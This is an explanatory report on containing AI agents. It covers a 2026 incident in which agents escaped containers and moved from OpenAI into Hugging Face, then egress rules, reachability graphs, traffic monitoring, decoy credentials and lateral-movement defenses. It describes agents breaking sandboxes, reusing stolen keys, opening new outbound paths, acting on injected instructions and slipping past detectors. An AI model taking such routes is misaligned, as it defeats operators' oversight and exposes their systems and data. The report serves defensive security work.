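An AI attacker does make such weaknesses easier to find, because it can quickly test ones that a human intruder might overlook or not bother to try. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, but the agents could quickly try another path after each failure. noze counts 7,677 actions on July 11 alone.

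noze concludes that the chain of defenses at Hugging Face "broke on identities, not on code". This is a fair description of how the agents spread, but it leaves out how they got in. Both entry flaws were in the software that processed datasets, and Hugging Face closed them as part of its response. Fixing them earlier would have stopped this particular entry, so the Hugging Face half of the case is also an argument for securing the host's software. The OpenAI half supports the broader argument more directly, because the way out was a service that the containers had permission to use.

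The published details of the breach come mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings, but no outside investigator has published a full forensic account.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's new design assumes that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk or untrusted code from models must now run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that compromises that kernel must still get past the software separating the virtual machine from the host. OpenAI had reason to want this barrier, because on July 19 agents used a kernel flaw to escape an Artifactory container and gain root access on the host.

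But virtual machines would not have closed the route through Artifactory, so the network changes seem more important. OpenAI is putting two layers of network isolation around these workloads, one at the sandbox and another in the wider cluster's infrastructure. The layers are meant to be independent, so that an agent would still be restricted by the cluster's rules if it disabled those at its sandbox.

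This helps only if the layers don't share an exception. If both had allowed connections to Artifactory in July, an agent could have passed through them with a permitted request and then exploited the server as before. OpenAI's plan therefore also covers supporting services, which the company is isolating, restricting or replacing. It has removed Artifactory from the research environment.

Another change prevents workloads and compromised services from altering their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. Without this change, an agent that gains administrative control can remove the restrictions on it. During the July 19 episode, agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers, and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. No system that an agent can take over should have the authority to create such connections.

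OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the environment regularly and check that the restrictions work. Such attacks are a much better check than reading the configuration, which in May would have shown containers with no direct internet access. OpenAI doesn't report results from such tests of the new design, and it says several of the changes are still in progress.

OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from direct and indirect internet access, except through a cached service for workflows that need it, and this exception is the biggest uncertainty. Other research workloads may get permission to fetch live pages through the same service. WebCache had a similar purpose, and agents used it in May to write to Hugging Face. The new service should be much harder to misuse in that way if it can only return stored copies to high-risk workloads. If those workloads can make it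 send requests of their own, they will still have a route to the internet similar to the one OpenAI is trying to close.

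## Network segmentation, control of outgoing connections and traffic monitoring

With network segmentation, the housing charity could put its agent's server and the office file server in separate network zones, with a firewall between them that passes or drops connections according to rules. If no rule lets the agent's server connect to the file server, a hijacked agent's attempts to connect will fail.

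Segmentation overlaps with sandboxing, since many sandboxes include a network rule, but a sandbox mainly limits what a program can do on its own machine. Authorization is how a service controls what a caller may do once connected. The charity's firewall can let the agent reach the accounting service, but it can't distinguish viewing an invoice from changing a supplier's bank details, because both travel over the same encrypted connection. Only the accounting service can allow one and refuse the other. The file server has no authorization and accepts every machine on the office network, so only segmentation would keep the agent out.

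The same kinds of rules control egress.

### From default deny to a filtering proxy

Under a default-deny rule, the firewall blocks every connection except those that another rule permits. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker, because an attacker can register a new web address in minutes.

In Kubernetes, the operator writes a network policy, which selects pods (small groups of containers that run together) and lists the connections they may make. Once a policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, Kubernetes treats every unlisted outgoing connection as forbidden. A network plugin on each machine in the cluster enforces this from outside the pod. If the plugin doesn't support network policies, the cluster still accepts the policy but doesn't enforce it.

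A policy's name doesn't reliably show what it allows either. In a guide to running OpenClaw on Kubernetes, the software company Red Hat advises that an agent which uses only a ticket system and a database should be able to reach only those two. The guide's example policy has "default-deny-egress" in its name, but it allows connections on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, and shows no limit on where they go. A hijacked agent under that policy could send data to almost any website.

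Standard network policies identify outside services by numeric address, and large services change their addresses often. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, lists this as a practical difficulty. Name-aware policies avoid the problem by using DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. When the agent looks up a permitted name, the network plugin records the addresses in the answer and allows connections to them.

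Podala Narasimha considers it necessary to have rules that control outgoing traffic by domain name, and compares support for them in three managed Kubernetes services. Google's service allows at most 50 IP addresses per name. Microsoft's offers the rules through a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Amazon's standard plugin doesn't support them, so the operator has to install another plugin or force traffic through a proxy.

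DNS needs its own limits, because a lookup can carry a little data to whoever runs the domain. Podala Narasimha's example policy restricts outside connections to a single model endpoint but lets the agent look up any name, which leaves this channel open. A DNS server that resolves only allowlisted names would close it. DNS filtering can't replace the firewall, though, since a program can connect to an IP address without a DNS lookup.

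A filtering proxy is a server that makes outside connections on the agent's behalf. A firewall blocks all other outgoing connections, and the proxy checks each requested site against an allowlist. Because web traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally identify the site but can't read what the agent sends. An operator can also have the proxy decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Sophos warns that this can be expensive and that network controls fail in ways that are hard to debug. A proxy that decrypts traffic is also an attractive target, because every document and password the agent sends passes through it in readable form.

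The internal address of the cloud metadata service should have its own rule. Most cloud machines can query this service for information about themselves, often including temporary credentials, and an attacker may trick an agent that fetches web pages into querying it. Few agents need the service, so blocking it rarely causes problems. According to the security vendor Elastic, the allowlist for dataset addresses initially blocked attempts to reach the service during the Hugging Face intrusion. *Caging the Agents* permits its security-audit agents to reach the service, so the cloud accounts behind those agents should have very few rights.

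| Control | What it checks | Where it runs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address-based network policy | Numeric address and port | Network plugin on each machine | Unwanted sites that share an address with a permitted one |
| Name-aware network policy | Name looked up, then address | Network plugin on each machine | The same shared addresses |
| DNS filtering | Name looked up | DNS server | Connections made without a lookup |
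| Proxy without decryption | Site requested | Separate proxy, plus a firewall that blocks other routes | Everything inside the encrypted connection |
| Proxy with decryption | Full web address and content | Same | Data disguised as ordinary content |
| Metadata block | One known internal address | Machine's firewall or network plugin | Credentials stored elsewhere |

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

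An operator could also tell the agent not to send private data to strangers, but a fooled model may ignore that instruction, as it may ignore SecureClaw's written rules.

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that security should be enforced outside the agent. They point out that the end-to-end argument, a design principle from 1984, applies when only the endpoints of a network can do a job completely. An agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably block its own leaks, so that job belongs outside it. The principle is often taken to mean, more broadly, that networks should stay simple and leave complex work to the endpoints, which would favor putting security in the agent. The paper also draws on earlier research on company networks, which showed that a policy works only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces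 it.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents behind a proxy on the same machine. The proxy belonged to root, the agent ran as an ordinary user, and a firewall rule blocked that user from connecting any other way. The proxy also checked the IP address behind each permitted name, so that an allowed name couldn't lead to the metadata service or a private network. Before each run, automated probes tried to get around the restrictions, and the run went ahead only if the restrictions held.

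This design is careful, but it is still host-level hardening, so an agent that gained root could switch off both the proxy and the firewall rule. A firewall on separate equipment doesn't have this weakness, which is why OpenAI's network controls could block an agent that already had root on its virtual machine.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the allowlist. Sophos suggests letting an agent propose a new destination as a change to a configuration file, which takes effect only when a person approves it. The reviewer has to judge what the new destination could do with whatever the agent sends it, and a list of permitted sites helps little with that.

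### The reachability graph

A directed graph is a better aid. Each point in the graph is a machine or service, and an arrow from X to Y means that data can pass that way, either because X connects to Y itself or because X forwards what others send. The agent's reach is every point that can be reached by following arrows from the agent.

Take a software company's support agent, A. It uses a model API, M, and a ticket system, T. It also uses a package mirror, P, a local server that keeps copies of software packages and fetches missing ones from the internet, I. At first the agent can browse freely, so the arrows are:

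A→M, A→T, A→P, A→I, P→I

The agent can reach M, T, P and I. If the operator adds a default-deny rule that removes A→I, the agent can still reach all four, because the path A→P→I remains. OpenAI's package server was in the same position as P.

The path shows where to check for a leak, though it doesn't prove that one is possible. A mirror that fetches only named packages from one public registry sends that registry little more than a name and a version number. If the mirror has a flaw, or fetches from any address it receives, it could pass on anything. Replies return along the same path, so a hostile package could bring the agent new instructions even if no private data left.

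The operator can block the agent's connection to the package mirror, but then the agent can't install anything during a task. Blocking the mirror's connection to the internet is usually less disruptive. A scheduled job in another network zone then loads approved packages onto the mirror, and the agent has to wait for anything new, including security fixes.

The other two services may have more arrows. Many ticket systems email the customer when somebody adds a comment, which gives T→I. Some model providers also run web searches for the agent, which gives M→I. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the network traffic of agents at work, including Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When Claude Code searched the web, most of the traffic went to the model provider, because the search ran there. When it fetched a particular page, its own machine looked up the site and downloaded the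 content. A firewall around the agent would therefore stop the fetch but not the search.

| Arrow | One way to cut it | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| A→I | Default-deny rule for the agent | Direct browsing |
| P→I | Load approved packages on a schedule | New packages between loads |
| T→I | Hold the agent's comments until a person releases them | Instant replies to customers |
| M→I | Turn off searches run by the provider | Web search |

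All four arrows must be cut, because any one left in place keeps the internet within reach. After the cuts, only M, T and P are reachable. The model provider still receives everything in the agent's context unless the company runs a model on its own machines, which Red Hat recommends where possible.

The firewall's rules show only the connections that start at the agent. Onward connections from the ticket system, the package mirror and the model provider depend on those services' own settings, which other teams or companies usually manage. Somebody has to ask what each service can fetch, forward or publish, and then test the answer by trying to send a harmless message out through it.

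An allowlist can miss a lot without this step, as a real episode shows. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs how a large group of AI agents coordinated through somebody else's wiki. It finds that the agents reported reaching outside addresses almost entirely through allowlisted public services that fetch pages on request.

### Permitted destinations that accept anything

Operators can usually remove services that fetch arbitrary pages from an agent's allowlist, but it's much harder to remove a service that the agent needs for its work and that stores any data people upload.

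*Caging the Agents* gives each type of agent its own allowlist. Research and development agents can reach a model API, GitHub and a project tracker, while operations agents can reach the model API, Slack and Telegram. The paper claims that these agents can't send data to arbitrary email servers or web addresses, whatever instructions they receive. A similar allowlist would have stopped the charity's agent from uploading documents to an unfamiliar website.

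Anyone can open an account on GitHub, Slack or Telegram. A firewall rule that allows connections to GitHub therefore covers everyone's repositories, not just the company's. If an attacker gets the agent to write to a repository that the attacker can read, the firewall allows the connection because it goes to GitHub.

To prevent this, the operator has to control which account the agent uses within the site. If the web address includes the account or repository, a decrypting proxy can allow only the company's own. If the account depends on the credential, a separate process can hold the company's credential, add it to each request and reject requests that use any other. Podala Narasimha notes that Google Cloud's service perimeters can also limit where data flows among Google's own services, even when the caller has valid credentials.

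Sophos describes a stricter arrangement in which the agent never composes the network request. It picks an operation such as "list the firewall rules", and a separate process makes the call in a fixed format, so the agent can't choose a different site or account. However, somebody has to define each operation, and the agent can't experiment with services that nobody has prepared. Sophos advises starting with the three to five most sensitive services, which seems about right for a small team.

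Even an agent restricted to the company's own Slack workspace could post in a channel that includes outside guests. Pirch and colleagues therefore argue that agents need filtering inside messaging services as well as at the network boundary, and find that few agents have either.

Tran and colleagues propose requiring a specific permission for each transfer, covering the destination, the type of data and the purpose. The charity's agent could then ask a supplier about an invoice that supplier had issued, but could not send it another supplier's invoice. Fixed rules would handle clear cases, and a separate system that considers the context would handle the rest. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead this system through the context the agent supplies, and they report no tests of the design.

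### What an allowlist costs a coding agent

Davidovich and colleagues measured how restrictions like these affect agents' performance. They ran 12 models, each in its own agent software, on 89 programming and system-administration tasks. Each agent tried every task three times under three policies. The first gave it root access and an open network. The second removed only root access. The third, strict policy also limited web access to 205 domains, made system files read-only and removed further privileges.

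Under the strict policy, every agent's task success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by 16% to 167%.

These figures probably overstate how much the allowlist lowers success rates, because the strict policy changed several things at once and made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% without root and 65.1% under the strict policy. Most of the loss came from removing root, while the allowlist, the read-only files and the extra privilege limits together lowered the rate by another 1.8 points.

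The allowlist hindered the agents so little because they could usually find what they needed on permitted sites. The tasks' reference solutions used 30 outside domains, 21 of which weren't on the list. In every task except one, however, the agent could get an equivalent package or file from a permitted site. In 200 runs that the researchers read closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building such workarounds.

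This is good news for anyone worried that an allowlist will make a coding agent useless. It is little evidence about security, which Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure, and 205 domains would make a very large reachability graph. Few others have measured security either. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, lists only one paper under network egress control. The case for egress rules rests mostly on incidents like the one at OpenAI and on the reasoning above.

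### Agents that need to browse

An allowlist suits coding agents because packages come from a fairly small number of well-known places. Operators can't list in advance every source an agent will need to research suppliers or read the news, and Sophos says a strict allowlist makes such an agent less useful.

One option is to give the agent stored copies of web pages. If the cache is inside the company's network and never fetches pages on demand, the agent's requests don't leave that network. The agent then can't read recent pages, pages nobody has stored or anything behind a login. A cache that fetches missing pages on demand is more useful, but it restores a connection to the internet.

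Another is to let the agent fetch pages but not submit anything. This can still leak data. *Takedown* (2025), a study of attacks on coding agents, explains that a request for a page can itself contain private data, which the site's owner then receives. One agent in the study fetched pages without asking the user, so an attacker could have used it to extract whatever was in its context. The agents in the wiki episode were also under a rule that allowed only reading requests, but it didn't stop them from using the wiki.

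Read-only fetching is a better safeguard if the agent can't write web addresses itself and may open only links from the user or a search service. The agent then can't open pages whose addresses it would have to construct, such as results from a site's own search form. An attacker could still offer it many links on a hostile page and learn something from which one it opened, but stealing a set of invoices this way would be slow.

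The operator can also split the work between a browsing agent, which has internet access but no private data or useful credentials, and a second agent, which has the private data but can't reach the internet. Podala Narasimha recommends a related split between an agent that reads untrusted material and one that plans actions.

Text from the browsing agent can still carry a prompt injection to the private agent, much as attacks on CaMeL systems succeeded at handovers. The private agent's questions can also carry private data out. Limiting the agents to short messages in a fixed format reduces both risks. For example, the charity's private agent might send a company registration number and get back "active", "dissolved" or "not found". A hijacked browsing agent could then use that exchange only to give a wrong answer, which may still matter if a payment depends on it.

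Of these options, the split seems best for work with private data, because it doesn't depend on recognizing a leak. But it suits some tasks badly. For example, an agent comparing a confidential contract with current market prices needs many details of the contract before it can search for the right prices.

### What each kind of record shows

Any connection the rules permit can still carry an attack, so operators also monitor traffic. Suppose the charity's server uploads four megabytes to a file-sharing site one morning.

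Flow records, which summarize each connection, show the two addresses, the time and the four megabytes, and they take little storage to keep for every machine. DNS logs add the name of the site if the agent looked it up through the charity's own DNS server. A decrypting proxy's log can show that the upload consisted of 30 invoices, but none of these records shows why the upload happened.

To find out why an agent opened a connection, the operator needs a record linking the connection to the tool call that caused it. The software that runs the tools gives each call an identifier, and the proxy stores that identifier with the connection. The charity could then see that the upload came right after the agent read an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier, and that the bookkeeper had not asked for it. Red Hat recommends tracing agents this way with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for following a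 request through several systems, so that operators can find out which prompt led to an action.

| Record | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flow records | Addresses, ports, times and volume | No site names or content |
| DNS logs | Names each machine looked up | Misses connections made without a lookup |
| Decrypting proxy logs | Full web addresses and content | Cost, and the log fills with private data |
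| Joined records | The request, tool call and connection together | Needs changes to the agent's software |

Joined records are the most useful of these for an agent, but a compromised agent may write false entries about its own tool calls. The operator should therefore take the connection data from the network and, if possible, the tool calls from a gateway that the agent can't alter. A connection without a matching tool call is then worth investigating, though some will be harmless, because a single shell command can start programs that open many connections of their own.

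### Why hostile traffic looks ordinary

A hijacked agent uses the same model, tools and accounts as before, so its traffic often differs from normal traffic only in a small detail.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looked for agents retrieving something from memory and then sending a message, which is how an attacker might steal stored data. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team follows the same steps. In tests of ordinary sessions on 13 models, the detector flagged the sessions in which the agent recalled something before sending. These sessions differed from theft only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design.

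*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) found a similar problem in detecting unapproved agents on company computers. It compared an agent with an ordinary program built to run the same script and make connections in the same pattern, but to a different service. Rules based only on behavior flagged either both or neither.

Li and colleagues tested detection on a larger scale. They collected traffic from 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 existing methods for analyzing encrypted traffic. The methods could use the size, timing and direction of the data, but not its content or the addresses involved. In the hostile runs, agents attacked a web application, wrote malicious code or tried to escape a sandbox.

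All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless. One method got exactly that score while catching three of the 20 hostile runs. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the hostile runs.

Four methods caught almost every attack on the web application and none of the other hostile runs. Attacking a website creates unusual traffic, but writing malicious code looks much like writing any other code. Some other methods did much better, including one that caught 17 hostile runs with two false alarms.

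A company monitoring its own network can see where each connection goes, an advantage that Li and colleagues removed on purpose. But the hostile agents in these tests carried out harmful tasks from the start. An agent that spends an hour working on real invoices and then sends a single harmful email may be harder to spot.

The destination of traffic doesn't always help identify an attack either. Elastic reports that the agents in that intrusion controlled compromised machines through Hugging Face's own site and other ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites, and moved between them.

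### Twenty hostile connections among two million

Even a detector that can distinguish hostile connections from ordinary ones will raise mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of traffic that is hostile, is very low. Suppose a company's agents make 2 million connections a day and 20 of them are hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile connections and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones would be excellent, but it would raise about 2,000 false alarms a day and about 20 correct ones.

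True alarms: 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

False alarms: 1,999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 2,000

About one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking them all, at five minutes each, would take 168 hours a day. Catching 100% of hostile connections instead of 99% would hardly change anything. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.001% would leave 20 false alarms a day, and about half of all alarms would then be real.

Supporting a claim that a detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, by a standard rule of thumb. Several of the methods Li and colleagues tested raised no false alarms in 189 harmless runs, but by the same rule, their true rates could be as high as 1.6%.

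Published false-positive rates for agents are also far above 0.1%. Agent-Sentry, a system that learns an agent's normal sequences of actions and blocks departures from them, stops 94.3% of successful injections on two benchmarks and lets 95.1% of harmless runs through, according to the *Balkanization* survey. The other 4.9% are false positives, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines the term. If ten of 10,000 daily runs were hostile, a system with those rates would stop about nine attacks and block about 490 legitimate runs. The false-positive rate might be lower in an office where the agent does the same few jobs every day. But each false positive interrupts somebody's work, and *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that users can lose trust in such a detector within a day.

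The simple calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each connection as a separate problem. If all 20 hostile connections belong to one intrusion, the company needs to catch only one of them early enough. A much stricter detector that caught just 20% of hostile connections would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one, if its misses were independent. Misses often aren't independent, because an attacker who gets past a detector once will probably get past it again in the same way. Still, accepting a lower detection rate in exchange for far fewer false alarms makes sense for intrusions that take many steps, though it doesn't help against a theft that takes a single request.

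Tight egress rules can also reduce false alarms. If they let the company exclude 95% of its connections from this detector, the remaining 100,000 would produce only about 100 false alarms a day. The company would have to be confident that the excluded connections couldn't carry an attack, so it shouldn't exclude connections to GitHub unless something also restricts the account.

### Combined signals and decoy credentials

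Combining signals can reduce false alarms much further. Suppose a second detector, perhaps one that looks for access to credential files, is as accurate as the first. If the two made mistakes independently, requiring both to raise an alarm would leave about two false alarms a day and still catch between 19 and 20 of the hostile connections.

Mistakes are rarely independent in practice. For example, installing a package may involve an unfamiliar site, a large download and a new program at once. An attacker may also trigger one signal and avoid the other. Even for approved agents, Elastic recommends keeping alerts on for a few important outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or a new program contacting an unusual site. It considers alerts based on sequences of events useful but easier to evade.

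Elastic also notes that Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion when a language model reviewed security alerts and connected signals that might have looked minor separately. This is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how often the method detects intrusions. Elastic sells a similar product, and its demonstration replayed the intrusion with mock data.

Repeated blocked connections may mean that an agent is under attack, or just that it is trying to install something. Podala Narasimha calls a spike in refused tool calls a strong sign of an injection attempt. Davidovich and colleagues' results suggest caution, at least for network refusals. Their tests involved no attacker, yet about a quarter of the strict-policy runs with complete records included at least one blocked connection, and those runs averaged 10.5 each.

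Decoy credentials avoid much of this ambiguity. A decoy is a fake key that looks real, placed where an intruder might find it. It opens nothing of value, but any attempt to use it raises an alarm. No real task needs the key, so false alarms should be rare even among millions of connections.

An agent using a decoy key is much stronger evidence of an attack than an agent reading the file that contains it. An agent searching a folder for an invoice may read every file in it, including the decoy, so an alarm on reading would often be false. A persistent agent might also try a key it came across without any attacker involved, as OpenAI's agents did with real keys, but the operator would want to know about that too.

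Sophos proposes a related check on real secrets. The monitoring system stores a fingerprint of each secret and the service where it belongs, and raises an alarm if the secret appears in traffic to anywhere else. To avoid compiling the list by hand, it can treat the first destination recorded for each secret as legitimate, but it would then approve an attacker's destination if the attacker used the secret first. The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to detect the secrets, and a simple search won't find one that the attacker has encoded.

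A list of approved recipients would have stopped the charity's agent from emailing invoices to an outsider, and the charity could draw one up from its supplier register. Decoys and secret fingerprints would have missed the email because the agent used its own mailbox and the stolen data contained no keys.

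## Lateral movement from a compromised agent, and how to contain it

A hijacked agent that can't send data to the internet may still be able to reach other systems inside the company. Moving from one compromised system or identity to others is called lateral movement. It is easily confused with privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system the attacker has already entered. At Hugging Face, an attacker escalated privileges by gaining root on a production machine, then moved laterally by using a stolen secret to enter other clusters.

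Intruders often need both lateral movement and privilege escalation, but someone who hijacks an AI agent may not need to escalate. Much of host-level hardening exists to prevent escalation, but the attacker who hijacked the charity's agent could use the accounting service and the mailbox without escalating.

### Three routes to other systems

The most familiar route is a network connection. A hijacked agent connects to a machine that trusts the local network or has a security flaw, and the attacker takes control of that machine. Segmentation blocks the connection unless a rule allows it.

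An attacker can also move laterally by using the agent's credentials and delegated authority, which is permission to act for somebody else. The attacker uses the agent's keys to log in to another service, or copies the keys and logs in from a different machine. Segmentation can fail to stop this because the firewall has to let the agent reach the services it works with, and a login from outside with a copied key never passes through the agent's firewall.

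Agents also act on each other's messages. If a coordinating agent reads reports from other agents, a hijacked agent can put instructions in its report, and the coordinator may carry them out with its own credentials. The firewall permits the connection because the agents have to exchange reports, and the attacker can harm a system without ever connecting to it.

*Caging the Agents* describes an incident from a two-week study that Natalie Shapira led on OpenClaw agents. An outsider persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with them and keep it in an online document that outsiders could edit. Someone later added "holidays" to the document, each with its own duties. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorized emails.

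Network rules can still limit the use of stolen credentials if the destination enforces the rules, as Hugging Face's main database reportedly did with its address allowlist. But an allowlist doesn't stop a hijacked agent that works from a permitted address.

The reachability graph from the discussion of egress can cover all three routes if we add two kinds of arrow. One goes from X to Y when X holds a credential that Y accepts, and the other goes from X to Y when Y acts on messages from X. An agent's blast radius then includes everything an attacker can reach from that agent by following arrows of any kind.

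### The May 2026 intrusion that Sysdig attributes to an AI agent

An attacker may need little besides credentials. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes a real example, an attack that Clark's team at the cloud security company Sysdig recorded on May 10. The attacker used a known flaw to enter an internet-facing server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser.

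The server held two cloud credentials. The attacker used one to read a private login key from a cloud secret store. That key gave access to a bastion, a machine through which administrators enter an internal network. A file on the bastion contained the password to an internal database, and the attacker copied the database's structure and contents.

The eight sessions on the bastion took 113 seconds in all, and less than six minutes passed between the first use of the cloud credential and the last database query. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline covers about 69 minutes. Most of that was a pause before the attacker used the stolen credential.

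Restricting the marimo server's outgoing connections would not have stopped the later steps once the attacker had the keys, because the attacker used them from Cloudflare addresses. The attacker spread 12 requests to the cloud provider over 11 addresses in 22 seconds, so an alarm that counts requests from each address would probably have missed them. But the bastion accepted logins from these public addresses too, so limiting logins to the company's own network would have made the stolen key much harder to use. The secret store could also have refused the request for that key, since a notebook server probably didn't need an administrator's login key.

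Clark infers from the recorded commands that an AI agent was choosing the steps as it went. The attacker guessed the names of database tables without knowing which application used the database, and all but one of the guesses resembled the same application's tables. A comment in Chinese among the commands translates as "See what else we can do." The attacker also formatted the output for another program to read and reused values from earlier results.

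The case is plausible, but no evidence from the attacker's side confirms it. Clark concedes that a well-written script could show any one of the formatting signs and also reuse earlier results. He doesn't say whether the systems were real or decoys, and Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. The defensive lesson doesn't depend on the attribution, because a person with the same keys could have followed the same path, though perhaps more slowly.

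### Twenty agents and twenty systems

Suppose a hotel group runs twenty agents and has twenty internal systems, such as bookings, payroll and supplies. To save work, the IT team gives every agent the same credential, which opens every system. An attacker who compromises any one agent can then reach all twenty systems.

The team replaces the shared credential with separate ones. Each agent can now access two systems, and each system is open to two agents. An attacker who compromises one agent can then reach only two systems, unless one of them is the secret store or the orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to the agents.

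An attacker who can read the whole secret store gets the credentials for everything else. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can tell every agent to use its own credentials on the attacker's behalf. Suppose that both are among the twenty systems and that two agents have access to the store and two others to the orchestrator. Four agents then lead to all twenty systems, and sixteen lead to two each:

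(4 × 20 + 16 × 2) ÷ 20 = 5.6

| Arrangement | Systems reached on average | Systems reached at worst |
|---|---|---|
| One shared credential | 20 | 20 |
| Separate credentials, with full access to the store or orchestrator for four agents | 5.6 | 20 |
| Separate credentials, with limited access to both | 2 | 2 |

The average assumes the attacker is equally likely to compromise any agent. An attacker who can choose will pick one of the four, so the separate credentials have not improved the worst case. To improve it, the team has to limit what the store and the orchestrator will do for an agent. The store can give each agent only its own secrets, and the orchestrator can accept finished work from agents but no new tasks.

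Even then, the number of systems the attacker can reach, two in this case, doesn't measure the harm. Losing payroll and the bank account would be worse than losing ten systems that hold menus and cleaning rotas. Messages between agents can also increase the number of systems within reach. If two other agents act on whatever the compromised one reports, the attacker may reach six systems instead of two.

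More seriously, separate credentials limit the damage from each compromise but not the number of compromises. The twenty agents may all run the same model, so a malicious document that hijacks one could well hijack the others that read it. An attacker who can send it to all twenty may not need to move laterally.

### Identities, tokens and secret brokers

For agents to have separate credentials, each needs its own identity, an account that other systems recognize. Podala Narasimha gives every agent and every type of tool server its own Kubernetes service account, and keeps credentials out of the sandboxes that run generated code. Other systems can then grant each agent only the access it needs and log which agent acted.

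Separation fails if an attacker can take on another agent's identity. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used AI models to search a staging copy of its research platform for mistakes and found a cloud misconfiguration that let malicious actors impersonate other users. Separation also fails if an agent can change its own permissions. In some setups, editing a service account's settings can give it more cloud permissions, so Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to control the link between service accounts and cloud permissions.

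Narrow tokens restrict an identity further. A token is a limited-use credential, and its scope sets which service it opens and which actions it allows. Podala Narasimha recommends a standard called OAuth token exchange for agents that work on behalf of users. A gateway swaps the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent, and the tool permits only what both of them may do. Suppose the hotel group's payroll agent can open everyone's payslips. If a receptionist asks it for the manager's payslip, the tool will reject the request because she isn't allowed to open that payslip herself.

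Limiting an agent's token to permissions that both the agent and the requesting user hold works well against a user who tries to borrow the agent's authority, but much less well against prompt injection. If the payroll manager asks the agent to process a document that contains hostile instructions, the attacker can use every permission that the manager and the agent share.

Short token lifetimes protect mainly against the use of copied tokens after the attacker has lost access to the agent. An attacker who still controls the agent can have it request a new token when the old one expires. By Clark's timeline, the attacker in the Sysdig case first used the cloud credential 48 minutes after leaving the marimo server, so a token that lasted half an hour would have expired. An attacker who expected this could have acted sooner, however, since the later steps took only minutes.

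A secret broker keeps credentials out of the agent's process. *Caging the Agents* proposes running a second container beside each agent to hold its keys. The agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks the request's destination and size and the rate of requests, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

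The attacker can still send requests through the broker, which will add a valid key to each one it permits. Podala Narasimha argues that an agent can't leak a secret it never sees, which is true of keys but not of payslips or invoices, because the agent reads those. A single broker for all twenty agents would also be another secret store, with the same effect on the worst case. Giving each agent its own broker, holding only that agent's keys, avoids this but means running twenty brokers.

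### Checks on tool calls, messages and irreversible acts

A compromised agent makes requests with valid credentials, so a defense has to examine the requests themselves. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents send their tool calls to a gateway, which checks the agent, user, tool and arguments against a written policy. The agents have no direct connection to the Kubernetes API server, the service that changes what runs in the cluster.

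The same tool can be harmless or destructive depending on its arguments. An agent might reasonably change the number of running copies of a website from three to five, but changing it to zero would take the site down. A list of permitted tools can't distinguish the two requests, so the policy blocks any request to set the number to zero.

The reliability of such checks depends on the policy and on how requests are parsed. The developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested based its command allowlist on commands that agents often used in benchmarks. Eykholt and colleagues found that a command matching this list skipped the check for forbidden ones, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. A tool with a few fixed fields, such as a service's name and a number, is much easier to check than a shell command. But parsing a request correctly doesn't show whether a permitted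 action is wise, so a policy that allows restarts will allow one even when it would do serious harm.

Messages between agents need their own checks. In one of Shapira's cases, somebody changed their display name to match the owner's and took full control of an agent through a new channel. *Caging the Agents* addresses this by having the agent's software attach the sender's identity, the channel and the time to every message. Podala Narasimha relies on mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates.

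Authentication stops impostors, but a hijacked agent can still send hostile content under its own identity. In the CaMeL tests described earlier, the coordinating agent was who it claimed to be, but its summary contained an attacker's instruction. A certificate can show which agent sent the summary, but not where each sentence in it came from. The design in *Caging the Agents* is also weak because it relies on the model to follow an instruction to trust only the attached identity. It would be safer for ordinary software to reject messages from unapproved senders before the model reads them.

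The receiving agent's tools should also check whether the person who started the task was allowed to request the action. This requires that person's identity to be passed from agent to agent with the task, and Podala Narasimha notes that no standard for doing so exists yet.

Tool descriptions are an easily overlooked kind of message. The model reads them to decide when to use a tool, and an outside supplier can rewrite them months after the operator approves the tool. Podala Narasimha's gateway keeps a fingerprint of each approved description and quarantines the tool if the description changes. This method doesn't work for the tool's replies, because they are supposed to change.

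A person should first approve any action that is hard or impossible to undo, such as a payment or deletion. Podala Narasimha's gateway holds the call and shows the approver its exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval expires and applies only to that call, so the agent can't reuse it. This is much better than the GitHub assistant's approval system, where one tag counted as consent to anything.

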